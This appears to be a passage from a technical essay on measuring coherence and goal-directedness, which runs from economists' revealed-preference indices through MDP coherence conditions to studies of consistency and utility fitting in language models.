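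For example, suppose a buyer takes 1 unit of the first good and 7 of the second, written (1, 7), at prices (2, 1), and takes (7, 1) at prices (1, 2). Each bundle costs 9 when it is chosen, and the other would have cost 15, so the choices don't conflict. One utility function that fits both choices is the lower of 2a + b and a + 2b for a bundle (a, b). At the first prices, 2a + b is at most 9 for every affordable bundle, so none has a utility above 9, and (1, 7) reaches 9. The same holds for (7, 1) at the second prices.

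Now suppose that the buyer takes (4, 1) at prices (2, 1) and (1, 4) at prices (1, 2). Each bundle again costs 9, but this time the other would have cost only 6. The choices imply that the buyer strictly prefers each bundle to the other, so no increasing utility function fits. A buyer who likes expensive things might behave this way, but that goal depends on prices, and Afriat's theorem only allows goals about the goods themselves. The test therefore still requires a choice of which goals to allow, although it assumes nothing about which of those are likely.

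### Four sizes for one contradiction

GARP is a yes-or-no test. The table shows four indices that measure how far purchases are from satisfying it, with their values for the second buyer.

| Index | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat's index | The largest share of every budget that can count without causing a conflict | 2/3 |
| Varian's index | The same, with a separate share for each purchase, all as close to 1 as possible | Just under 2/3 for one purchase, 1 for the other |
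| Houtman–Maks index | The largest number of purchases that are consistent with each other | 1 of 2 |
| Money pump index | The money a trader could extract, as a share of spending | 1/3 |

To compute Afriat's index, also known as the critical cost efficiency index, we multiply the buyer's spending by a number e between 0 and 1 before comparing bundles. At e = 0.7, the 9 spent counts as 6.3, which is still more than 6, so the conflict remains. At e = 2/3, it counts as exactly 6, and neither preference is strict. Someone who tolerates wasting up to a third of each budget could therefore have made these choices.

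The money pump index comes from Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*. A trader buys (4, 1) for 6 when prices are (1, 2) and sells it to the buyer for 9 when they are (2, 1). The trader does the opposite with (1, 4), and makes a total profit of 6 on sales of 18. In general, if purchases 1 to n form a loop, in which the buyer prefers each bundle to the next and the last to the first, the index is

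MPI = sum over k of p_k · (x_k − x_{k+1}) / sum over k of p_k · x_k

where p_k are the prices at purchase k, x_k is the bundle bought, and x_{n+1} means x_1. The product p · x is the cost of bundle x at prices p.

Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024) prove in *Revealed preference with optimal transport* that this profit, the money a trader can pump out of a consumer, equals a monetary measure of the consumer's failure to maximise utility. In the example, if (4, 1) is worth a to the consumer and (1, 4) is worth b, the consumer could have saved 3 at the first prices by taking the other bundle, so the loss is 3 + b − a. At the second prices it is 3 + a − b. The losses add up to 6, which is the trader's profit, and no choice of a and b can make the total smaller.

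The indices can disagree completely. Echenique and colleagues construct three purchases that form a loop in which two of the three comparisons are exact ties. Reducing the budgets by any amount, however small, breaks the ties and the loop, so Afriat's index is 1. But the third comparison involves a large loss, so the money pump index is about 0.83 with one choice of numbers and comes as close to 1 as desired with others. Afriat's index depends only on the comparison that is easiest to break, while the money pump index adds up the losses from every comparison in the loop. The Houtman–Maks index ignores the size of the conflict, so it may discard a purchase that a tiny change in the budget would reconcile with the others.

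### Which indices a computer can calculate

GARP is easy to check. A program draws an arrow from each chosen bundle to every other observed bundle that was affordable at the time, then looks for loops with at least one strict preference. Standard methods take roughly n³ steps for n purchases.

Afriat's index requires only a few such checks. A conflict can appear only when e passes a ratio of another bundle's cost to the amount spent, and 25 purchases give at most 600 such ratios. In *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues sort the ratios and repeatedly test the middle one of those remaining, which gives the exact index in about ten checks. An older method by Hal Varian halves the range of possible values with each check, so ten checks give the index to within 0.001.

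The other indices are much harder to compute. Cherchye and colleagues prove that computing Varian's index is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. The Houtman–Maks index is harder still, since no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee a fixed fraction of the right answer unless P = NP. Their proof turns each point in a network of points and lines into a purchase, so that two purchases conflict exactly when a line joins their points. Finding the largest consistent set of purchases then means finding the largest set of points with no lines between them, which is a well-known hard problem.

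That construction needs as many goods as purchases. Boodaghians and Vetta, in *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs*, show that with two goods, every loop contains a conflict between two purchases and the index can be computed in polynomial time, but with three goods the problem is already NP-complete. They also report that if we count the purchases to remove instead of those to keep, a known algorithm comes within a factor that grows only slightly faster than log n, but no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor below 1.36 unless P = NP.

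Another proposed measure, the minimum cost index, is the total cost of the cheapest set of revealed preferences that we would have to ignore to make the rest consistent with maximising a utility function. Shiozawa's *Note on goodness-of-fit measures for the revealed preference test* proves that computing this index is also NP-hard.

The money pump index is easy to compute for one loop, but a person's purchases may contain very many loops. Echenique and colleagues calculate that 26 purchases allow about 4 × 10^25 loops. They suggest summarising a household by the mean or median index over its loops. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues show, in a comment also titled *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2013), that computing either one is computationally hard. They recommend the largest and smallest values instead, which can be computed in polynomial time.

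NP-hardness describes how the work grows with the amount of data, and most experiments are small. Integer-programming solvers, which search systematically through combinations of yes-or-no choices, find the exact Houtman–Maks and minimum cost indices for typical experimental data within seconds. Large records of supermarket purchases are harder to handle this way, which gives Afriat's index an advantage there.

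### How often would a random buyer pass?

A buyer can satisfy GARP by luck. Suppose the buyer in the example splits each budget between the two goods at random, with every split equally likely. The two choices conflict only if the buyer spends more than two thirds of the budget on the more expensive good both times. This happens with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so eight in nine random buyers look like perfect maximisers.

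Stephen Bronars turned this observation into a test in 1987. He simulated buyers who choose a random point on each budget line, and defined the experiment's power as the share of them who violate GARP. Here the power is 1/9, so passing is weak evidence of a goal. The average Afriat index of random buyers is 0.98, so a score of 0.98 would not be evidence of a goal either. But only one random buyer in 81 scores as low as 2/3, so a buyer with that score probably isn't choosing at random and may well have a systematic taste for whatever costs more.

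The test's power rises quickly with the number of purchases. About 97% of random buyers violate GARP if they face each of the two sets of prices ten times. The budget lines must also cross, because otherwise one budget contains everything in the other and the choices cannot contradict each other. Echenique and colleagues therefore warn that the test has little power when total spending varies much more than prices do.

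The baseline reintroduces an assumption that the indices avoid, because someone has to choose what counts as random buying. In the example, a random buyer who spends the whole budget on one good, chosen by coin toss, would make conflicting choices with probability 1/4 instead of 1/9. The coherence ratio requires a similar choice about random policies.

Measurement errors can also create conflicts. Echenique and colleagues studied two years of food purchases by 494 American households and found that 396 violated GARP. The typical money pump index was about 6%, or roughly $13 of the average household's $213 a month. A statistical test could not rule out that the households were rational and that errors in the recorded prices caused the conflicts. But the test rejects rationality too rarely by design, so this is not strong evidence that the households were maximising a utility function.

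### Twenty-five choices by 1,182 people

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports one of the largest experiments of this kind, with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue and a red account along a randomly drawn budget line. The computer then picked one of the two accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, each participant received one euro for every four points earned in one randomly chosen round.

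| | Participants | Simulated random choosers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,182 | 25,000 |
| Average Afriat index | 0.881 | 0.659 |
| Share scoring above 0.925 | More than half | About 5% |
| Share with no violations | 22.8% | 0% |

Every simulated chooser violated GARP, so the experiment had the highest possible power. The average of 0.881 means budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a participant's conflicts. By the Houtman–Maks index, an average of 22.4 of the 25 choices were consistent with each other. For a few participants, this index took too long to calculate, so Choi and colleagues could give only upper bounds. The experiment used two accounts, and Boodaghians and Vetta found a polynomial-time method for that case.

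No natural threshold exists for counting someone as a utility maximiser, but Varian suggested 0.95, and 45% of the participants exceeded it. In an earlier laboratory study with 93 students and staff at Berkeley, the average was 0.954, even though each person made 50 choices, which made the test stricter.

Participants whose scores were one standard deviation higher also belonged to households with 15–19% more wealth, after allowing for income, education and other characteristics. This suggests that the index measures more than skill at using a computer, though it doesn't prove that consistency makes people richer.

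A perfect score can still come from strange behaviour. Someone who puts every point in the blue account, whatever the prices, satisfies GARP and scores 1. The two accounts are equally likely to pay out, so this person often buys the more expensive chance of winning for no reason. Choi and colleagues therefore added a mirror image of every choice, with the accounts and their prices swapped, and computed the index again, which lowered the average from 0.881 to 0.733. This second score relies on the assumption about the goal that a sensible person doesn't care about the colour of an account.

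### Consistency without rewards along the way

In each round of that experiment, a participant chose directly from a set of outcomes. An agent in an MDP usually reaches an outcome only after many actions, so we need a way to compare actions by where they lead. John Wentworth proposed one in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024). Suppose an agent cares only about the state of the world at some final time. Then there must be values V that satisfy

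V_t(s) = max over a of V_{t+1}(s′)

where s′ is the state that action a leads to from s. This is the Bellman equation, the standard relation between the value of a state and the values of its successors, with the immediate payoff set to zero.

Wentworth illustrates it with a game in which a player has ten turns to change a number between 0 and 99, and only the final number earns points. If the player can turn 23 into 22, 23, 25 or 70, the value of holding 23 on one turn must equal the value of holding the best of those four numbers on the next turn. The equation is the same whatever the final numbers are worth, so an observer can check it without knowing the player's goal.

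In an online discussion of the idea, a reader objected that some value function always fits any policy. Wentworth replied that this is true only if the equation includes a payoff at every step. One can then choose any values and set the payoffs to make up the differences, much as one can give the robot cleaner a payoff for every move. Without payoffs, no value function fits some policies. For example, an agent that moves from state A to state B when it could have stayed must value B more than A, which is contradicted if it also moves from B to A when it could have stayed.

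That leaves the trivial solution, in which everything has the same value, so all actions tie. Wentworth handles it in two ways. In the strict version, the agent must choose at random between equally good actions, so a definite choice reveals a strict preference. In the weak version, the agent may break ties however it likes, but the values must not all be equal. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), a follow-up, also excludes this case.

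For a deterministic policy in a deterministic MDP, a program can check the condition much as it checks GARP. From each state and time, it follows the policy to the end and notes the final state. It then does the same with a different first action, following the policy after that. The first ending must be worth at least as much as the second. If these comparisons link all the endings into a single loop, all the endings must have the same value, and the policy fails the weak version. In Taxi, with 500 states, six actions and 200 steps, this takes about half a million comparisons, and the program doesn't need to sample any reward functions.

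In the two-room flat, the weak version agrees with the coherence ratio for rewards on rooms. A cleaner that always moves ends in the hall if its last move starts in the kitchen, and vice versa. Both rooms must then have the same value, so this cleaner fails. A cleaner that always stays where it is fails for the same reason. The two cleaners that settle in one room pass.

But the condition constrains only actions that rule out some ending, so it barely constrains what the cleaner does before its last move. Until then, the cleaner can still reach either room in time, so all its actions are equally good. A cleaner that wanders about and goes to the kitchen on the last move passes the weak version. Even a cleaner that goes straight to the kitchen and stays there fails the strict version, because it doesn't toss a coin while there is still time.

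At the other extreme, every action may rule out something. If each state can be reached by only one path, the final state records everything the agent did. We can then value each final state at minus the number of times the agent departed from the policy on the way there. This restates the trivial goal as a goal about final states, so every policy passes even the strict version. A language model's text has this structure if each state is the whole text so far.

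Another suggestion from the online discussion covers agents that discount later rewards. If only certain final states carry rewards, such an agent should always take the shortest path to whichever final state it heads for. For any two final states, there should also be a fixed number k such that the agent goes to the better one unless the other is at least k steps closer. With rewards of 10 and 5 and γ = 0.9, for example, k is 7. These comparisons should also allow us to rank all the final states. A measure of closeness could count how often a policy breaks these rules.

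Nobody has worked out such a measure in detail, and Wentworth says his essay doesn't cover approximation or chance events. Following the Houtman–Maks index, one could find the smallest number of states in which the policy would have to act differently to pass the test. This could be as hard as computing the index itself.

An agent can also have goals and still fail the condition. A reader of the essay gave the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act honourably all the time. Because Bob cares about what happens along the way, his behaviour may not fit any value function that looks only at final states.

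### A taxi that seemed to become less coherent

After their classifiers failed to mark down the taxi policies scrambled to violate Wentworth's condition, Xu and Rivera wondered whether the condition itself was at fault. They trained a Taxi agent by Q-learning with the game's normal rewards and, every 400 episodes, computed the average over the Q-table of

gap = |Q(s, a) − γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)|

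If training made the agent more coherent in Wentworth's sense, the gap should shrink towards zero. It grew instead.

The rewards explain why. Q-learning adjusts its table until Q(s, a) equals the immediate reward plus γ times the best value in the next state. The gap is then exactly the size of the immediate reward. In Taxi, each of the four moves has a reward of −1, while picking up or dropping off the passenger is almost always illegal and has a reward of −10. The average gap for a fully trained agent is therefore about (4 × 1 + 2 × 10) / 6 = 4. An untrained table usually contains only zeros, which is the trivial solution again, so an agent that has learned nothing gets a perfect score of 0.

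The growing gap therefore shows that the table was filling up with the values of a task with a payoff at every step, and is not evidence that the agent's behaviour became less coherent. A fully trained taxi delivers its passenger by the shortest route. If we give each state the value 0.99^d, where d is the number of steps left until delivery, the values exactly satisfy the discounted equation without payoffs and lead to the same route. The same behaviour can thus have a gap of 4 or 0, depending on which table of values describes it.

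Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the comparison is probably unfair, and conclude that requiring zero payoff is a very strong assumption. This is true for value tables, because most reinforcement learning tasks give rewards along the way. A fairer experiment would reward only the delivery, so that a well-trained agent's gap should be close to zero. It would also have to divide the gap by the spread of the values in the table. Otherwise, halving every reward would halve the gap, and the table of zeros would still score best.

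## What has been measured in language models?

Nobody can evaluate the exact definitions for a language model, and most of the approximations fail too. If a state is the whole text so far and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Computing the coherence ratio would require assigning a random reward to each of them and then finding an optimal policy. Computing MEG would require working out what a noisy maximiser does, which depends on the unknown probability of every possible reply from a user, a website or a program.

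Researchers therefore use narrower measures. Some state a goal in the prompt and check how well the model pursues it. Others have the model choose between outcomes or purchases and look for a utility function that fits the choices.

| Substitute | Closeness to which goal? | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing results on a task with the model's separately measured skills | The one in the prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
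| Comparing moves with the best route and decoding the model's internal map | The one in the prompt | GPT-OSS-20B |
| Testing budget choices for contradictions | Unknown | GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models of 2025 or earlier |
| Fitting utilities to choices between pairs of outcomes | Unknown | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen3.6 Plus |
| Fitting dollar values to stated prices | Unknown, on behalf of a described user | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 |
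| Classifying a model's activations by how it was trained | None | LLaMA-2-7B |

### Building towers from blocks

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* measures how fully a model uses its skills for a goal in the prompt:

GD = (R_model − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random)

R_model is the model's average result, R_random is the average result of random choices, and R_capable is the result the model would get if it fully used its skills.

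The tasks use simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a typical error of 10%.

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
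| Plan and execute | Also build the towers, despite random changes to 20% of actions and a 20% chance of a distracting Wikipedia excerpt at each step | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do all this without being told the heights | All of the above |

To find R_capable for the first task, the researchers asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts, each time adding recorded errors to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. With three blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm in total height and the tallest pair averages 16.25 cm. If the simulation predicts an average of 16.2 cm but the model's towers average 15.9 cm, the model scores (15.9 − 15)/(16.2 − 15) = 0.75.

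The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each task 30 times for each number of blocks from three to five. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Both came close to 1 on "plan and execute" but seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and the combined task. Most other models clearly fell short on some tasks, and the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks.

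A common failure was taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times as part of a larger task than when estimating a height was its only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once and built a poor pair of towers. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps in one long conversation, so the length of the conversation does not fully explain the failure. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level predicted from its skills.

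A low score does not show that a model lacks goals, because developers may have trained it to give short answers or finish quickly, and pursuing those aims lowers the score. The score can also be too high if the model makes little effort on the separate skill tests, which lowers its R_capable. The researchers left out models that reason at length before acting, because these often invented the environment's replies. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on models from 2026.

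### Wrong turns and wrong maps

An agent that makes a wrong move may have lost track of its goal or misread the map. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tries to distinguish these causes by examining the model's internals. The agent is GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, which sees a complete grid as text and has to reach a goal square one move at a time.

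The share of the agent's moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97.3% on 7 × 7 grids to 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids. It also fell from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in full mazes. The researchers also mirrored, rotated and transposed the grids and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference, so the agent was not relying on a habit such as preferring to go right.

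A useless key did influence the agent. When the agent needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with goals because games often link the two.

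They then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict each cell's contents from the agent's activations (the numbers it computes internally). The probe was right for about 70% of cells and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The researchers computed the best moves on this decoded map and compared them with the agent's mistakes. With few walls, 88% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one, which suggests that the agent was pursuing the goal with a faulty map. In full mazes the figure was 37%, which is weak evidence of this. If the decoded map has one best move and that move is wrong on the real grid, an agent choosing at random among the three wrong moves would match it a third of the time.

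The decoded map is also an imperfect record of what the agent believes. In nearly all conditions, the agent's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded map.

A second probe tested for plans by predicting the agent's moves from its activations. Using activations recorded before the agent began to reason, the probe predicted the next move correctly 40% of the time and all of the next four moves 13% of the time. Using activations recorded after reasoning, it did so 54% and 9% of the time. Guessing each move independently at random would be right 25% and 0.4% of the time, but routes often repeat the same move, so 0.4% is too low a baseline for four moves. The study did not test whether altering the internal map or plan would change the agent's behaviour.

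### Shopping with a budget

If a model's goal is unknown, a researcher can give it prices and a budget and apply the economists' test for contradictions to its choices. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) was an early example, which used 25 decisions in each domain and scored them with Afriat's index. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) later ran GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models 100 times each on choices about risk and on choices about sharing with others. All four scored significantly higher than simulated random choosers. GPT and DeepSeek were more consistent than Qwen and Llama. Qwen was more consistent than human subjects in choices about sharing, while Llama was less consistent than human subjects in choices about risk.

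*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) adapts the test to moral questions. The models answer the same survey several times, each time with a different but overlapping set of permitted answers. These sets take the place of budgets.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that language models look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others. It also questions the comparison with consumers. Consumer theory assumes one agent choosing from explicit budgets, but these tests treat a prompt as the budget and the generated text as the purchase.

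A model can get a perfect score by following a fixed rule, such as always spending half the money on each of two goods, just like the person who puts every point in one account. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) suggests varying the setting, from groceries to retirement savings to dividing time between tasks. Nobody seems to have published budget tests of the models released in 2026.

### Five hundred outcomes in pairs

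Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested a much wider range of preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models to pick the preferred outcome from a pair. They presented each pair several times, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

Their utility model gives every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and predicts

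P(model prefers x to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

Because there are 124,750 possible pairs of outcomes, Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of them. They started with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted utilities to the answers. They then added pairs whose estimated utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, and repeated the process. They scored the fit by how often the utilities predicted the preferred outcome in pairs left out of the fitting.

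This accuracy rose with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge which Mazeika and colleagues used to measure capability. Circular preferences became rarer as scores rose, falling below 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. If a model chose at random within each pair, a quarter of triples would be circular on average.

The largest models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

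The accuracy measures how well a single ranking describes the choices, whatever the ranking is. It does not score simple goals higher or compare the model with a mechanical rule. Pooling the two option orders can also hide a fault, because a model that always picks the first option appears to be indifferent between all outcomes.

### Do the preferences survive a change of question?

*Style over Story* (2025) reviews earlier research which found that small changes in phrasing and in the order of options can alter a model's apparent preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) includes such changes in its tests. For example, one version of a question about treating a deadly disease gives the number of people saved, and another gives the number who die.

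Mazeika and colleagues had checked for this problem in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options and placed them inside long software logs. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, changed the content of the options instead. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. The model chose between each of the seven versions and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. The seven results for an outcome against one alternative pass the strict test if the model never chooses a stronger version less often than a weaker one.

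| Model | Sets that pass, reasoning off | Sets that pass, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The average score across all 16 configurations was 59.5%. The models could tell which versions were stronger, since they chose the stronger of two versions 97% of the time in direct comparisons. Reasoning raised the scores of every GPT-5.4 model but lowered GLM-4.5's. Scores were lowest for statements about religion and personal freedom, and reasoning helped little there.

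The strict test exaggerates some faults and misses others. A model fails if its results dip once, even slightly, even though the results followed a rising curve closely on average. But a model that rejected all seven versions every time would pass, because its results would never fall. This may have helped Opus 4.6, whose choices changed little from the weakest version to the strongest. Opus 4.6 also wrote the versions, which may have given it another advantage.

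Larger models did not do consistently better, so this test did not reproduce the improvement with scale that Mazeika and colleagues reported. This does not refute their finding, because Ajayi and colleagues used a different measure, the clearest comparison involves only three GPT-5.4 models, and developers often train small models to imitate large ones.

### Prices that don't add up

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave models a description of a user's preferences and asked them to estimate how much that user would pay for flights, flats and hotel rooms. Suppose a model says the user would pay at most $400 for one flight and $450 for another, and the tickets cost $300 and $320. The user would gain $100 from the first and $130 from the second. If asked directly how much the second price would have to change to make the two offers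 equally good, a self-consistent model should answer that it would have to rise by $30.

Ford and colleagues put 300 such questions to each of six models, 15 times each, and fitted the dollar values that came closest to explaining all the answers. They split the questions into nine groups and tested whether one set of values could explain the answers in each group. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, failed this test in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed it in four. The typical remaining error was 2–6% of the price for flights and flats and 19–45% for hotels, though the hotel questions covered only three rooms.

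Most of the inconsistency came from changing the form of the question. Depending on the model, direct comparisons differed significantly from the separately stated values in 42–88% of cases. In 2–13% of cases, the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers.

Ford and colleagues' results are more recent than Mazeika and colleagues' and harder to reconcile with a single utility function, but they measure something different. The models were guessing someone else's preferences, and the test assumes that an extra dollar always has the same value. A ranking can also be consistent even when the dollar amounts are not. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, and people might be just as inconsistent.

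### A utility function that doesn't motivate

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the utility fitting on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus. The outcomes were about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic, so the good fit that Mazeika and colleagues found also holds for some 2026 models.

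Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work towards the outcomes they had chosen. The researchers asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and told it that if its text won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. That outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Three language models judged the texts without knowing which kind of outcome had been promised.

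| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the resulting text |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An explicit appeal to make an effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in the model's role | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from 50%, even across 8,400 pairs of texts. The models could have written better texts, because the appeal for effort improved them. What the sponsor would fund also mattered, because the models wrote worse texts when the outcomes were harmful. An agent that maximised its fitted utility would have tried harder for the outcomes it ranked highly.

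The experiment measured only writing quality. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice on donations and which requests they refused. The fitted utilities may therefore be a better description of what a model recommends or is willing to do than of how hard it works.

### Sparse losses in LLaMA-2

Xu and Rivera tried to apply their classifier method to LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They varied the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, instead of comparing sparse rewards with rewards everywhere. They fine-tuned two copies of the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The loss covered every token of each text for one copy, and a single token chosen at random for the other. They then trained a classifier to tell the two copies apart by their activations.

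Xu and Rivera tested the classifier on copies fine-tuned on Orca-Math, another set of mathematics problems. The classifier rated the copy trained on single tokens the most sparse, followed by one trained on ten tokens per text and then one trained on all tokens. They report an accuracy of over 70% for the dense loss, where guessing would give 50%. Repeating the experiment with a different random seed made almost no difference.

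Xu and Rivera acknowledge that a sparse loss is only analogous to a sparse reward. Rewarding one state instead of all of them changes what the agent should do, but choosing one token at random doesn't change what the model should learn, because the sparse loss equals the dense one on average. Both copies are learning to predict the same texts, but one gets a noisier signal. Even a sparse loss identifies the right token, whereas an agent has to discover which actions lead to a reward.

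The classifier may therefore have detected noise in the training instead of anything about goals. This would also explain why the copy trained on ten tokens came out in the middle. The classifier learned from many activations, but they came from only two fine-tuned models, one for each kind of training.

Xu and Rivera also applied the classifier to a model trained by direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better of two answers relative to the worse. The classifier labelled it sparse with about 66% accuracy. They count this method as sparse because it gives one training signal per text, but that signal depends on the probability of every token in both answers. "Dense" would be at least as good a label by the definition they used for the other models.

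## How can one tell whether an estimate is right?

An estimate of goal-directedness can fail in three ways. It can differ from the quantity the definition describes, because it used too few samples or a search stopped early. The quantity itself can depend on arbitrary choices, such as the prior over goals, the baseline, the variables or the discount factor. And an accurate, stable number can still measure something other than what people mean by agency.

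We can detect estimation errors by comparing estimates with exact answers in small environments, and reduce them with more data or a better search. More data doesn't reduce the effect of arbitrary choices. We have to test that effect by changing the choices one at a time and checking whether the scores, or at least the ranking, stay the same.

Testing whether a number measures agency is harder. We need systems that people would confidently call agents or non-agents for reasons unrelated to the measure. We can also check whether measures built on different ideas agree. *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies* says that different pairs of samplers may measure slightly different things, but expresses the hope that all of them capture some mixture of goal-directedness and coherence.

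### Four policies in two rooms

In the two-room flat we can work out every score exactly, so any disagreement between the scores comes from their definitions. The scores in the first three columns of numbers allow only fixed rewards for being in a room. MEG is measured in nats per move, for runs with an even number of moves.

| Policy | Coherence ratio | MEG, random start | MEG, start in kitchen | MEG, goals may concern actions |
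|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen and stay | 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Go to the hall and stay | 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always move | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

The two measures agree when the starts are random. A cleaner that stays put or always moves then spends half its time in each room on average, the same as if it chose by coin toss, so no room reward helps predict what it does.

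If every run starts in the kitchen, the cleaner that stays put never sees the hall. It behaves exactly like a cleaner whose goal is to be in the kitchen, so MEG gives it the maximum score. Its coherence ratio is still 0, because the ratio counts a policy as optimal only if its action is right in every room, including rooms it never enters. Both numbers are correct, since MEG measures what the cleaner does in practice and the ratio measures its whole policy. An observer who wants to know what the cleaner would do in the hall should start a run there. However, the ratio can give weight to choices that never matter, such as those in the one-fifth of Taxi's states that cannot occur in play.

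A fixed start also makes MEG sensitive to timing. If rewards may depend on the time as well as the room, we can reward the hall after odd-numbered moves and the kitchen after even-numbered ones. Then a cleaner that always moves scores 0.69 if it starts in the kitchen, but still 0 if its start is random.

In the last column, a utility function can reward whichever actions the cleaner takes, so every deterministic policy gets the maximum. Leaving actions out of the utility function doesn't prevent this if the function can depend on the whole sequence of rooms, because it can then reward every change of room. The coherence ratio still distinguishes the policies when rewards depend on transitions. At γ = 0.9, always moving scores 1.17 and staying put scores 0.12. The ratio depends on how many goals a policy serves, whereas a policy needs to serve only one goal to get the maximum MEG.

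The third measure, the agent-or-device method of Orseau and colleagues, can be applied to a run of 20 moves from each room, with one goal per room and the current room as the device's context. It gives odds of about 2 to 1 in favour of an agent for the two policies that settle in one room, and about 13 billion to 1 in favour of a device for the other two. All three measures therefore rank the policies alike. But if the method is applied only to the run from the kitchen, the odds for a cleaner that stays there are exactly even, because the rule "stay" predicts the run as well as the goal of being in the kitchen does. MEG gives the same run the maximum score because it compares the goal with random guessing, not with a simple rule.

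### A goal or a broken sensor?

Suppose the cleaner that always moves wants to be in the kitchen, but its sensor is stuck and always reports the hall. It leaves every room it enters and scores 0 on both measures when goals concern only rooms. A cleaner that wants to be in the hall, with a sensor that always reports the kitchen, behaves in exactly the same way.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the same policy.

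Inferring an agent's rewards is ambiguous even if it plans perfectly. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward changes no preference. We can resolve the rest by watching the agent in enough different environments. If the agent makes mistakes, however, more environments need not help, because a suitable planner can explain the new behaviour too. Suppose an AI system tries to serve a person without making assumptions about their planner. Whatever policy the system follows, some possible reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

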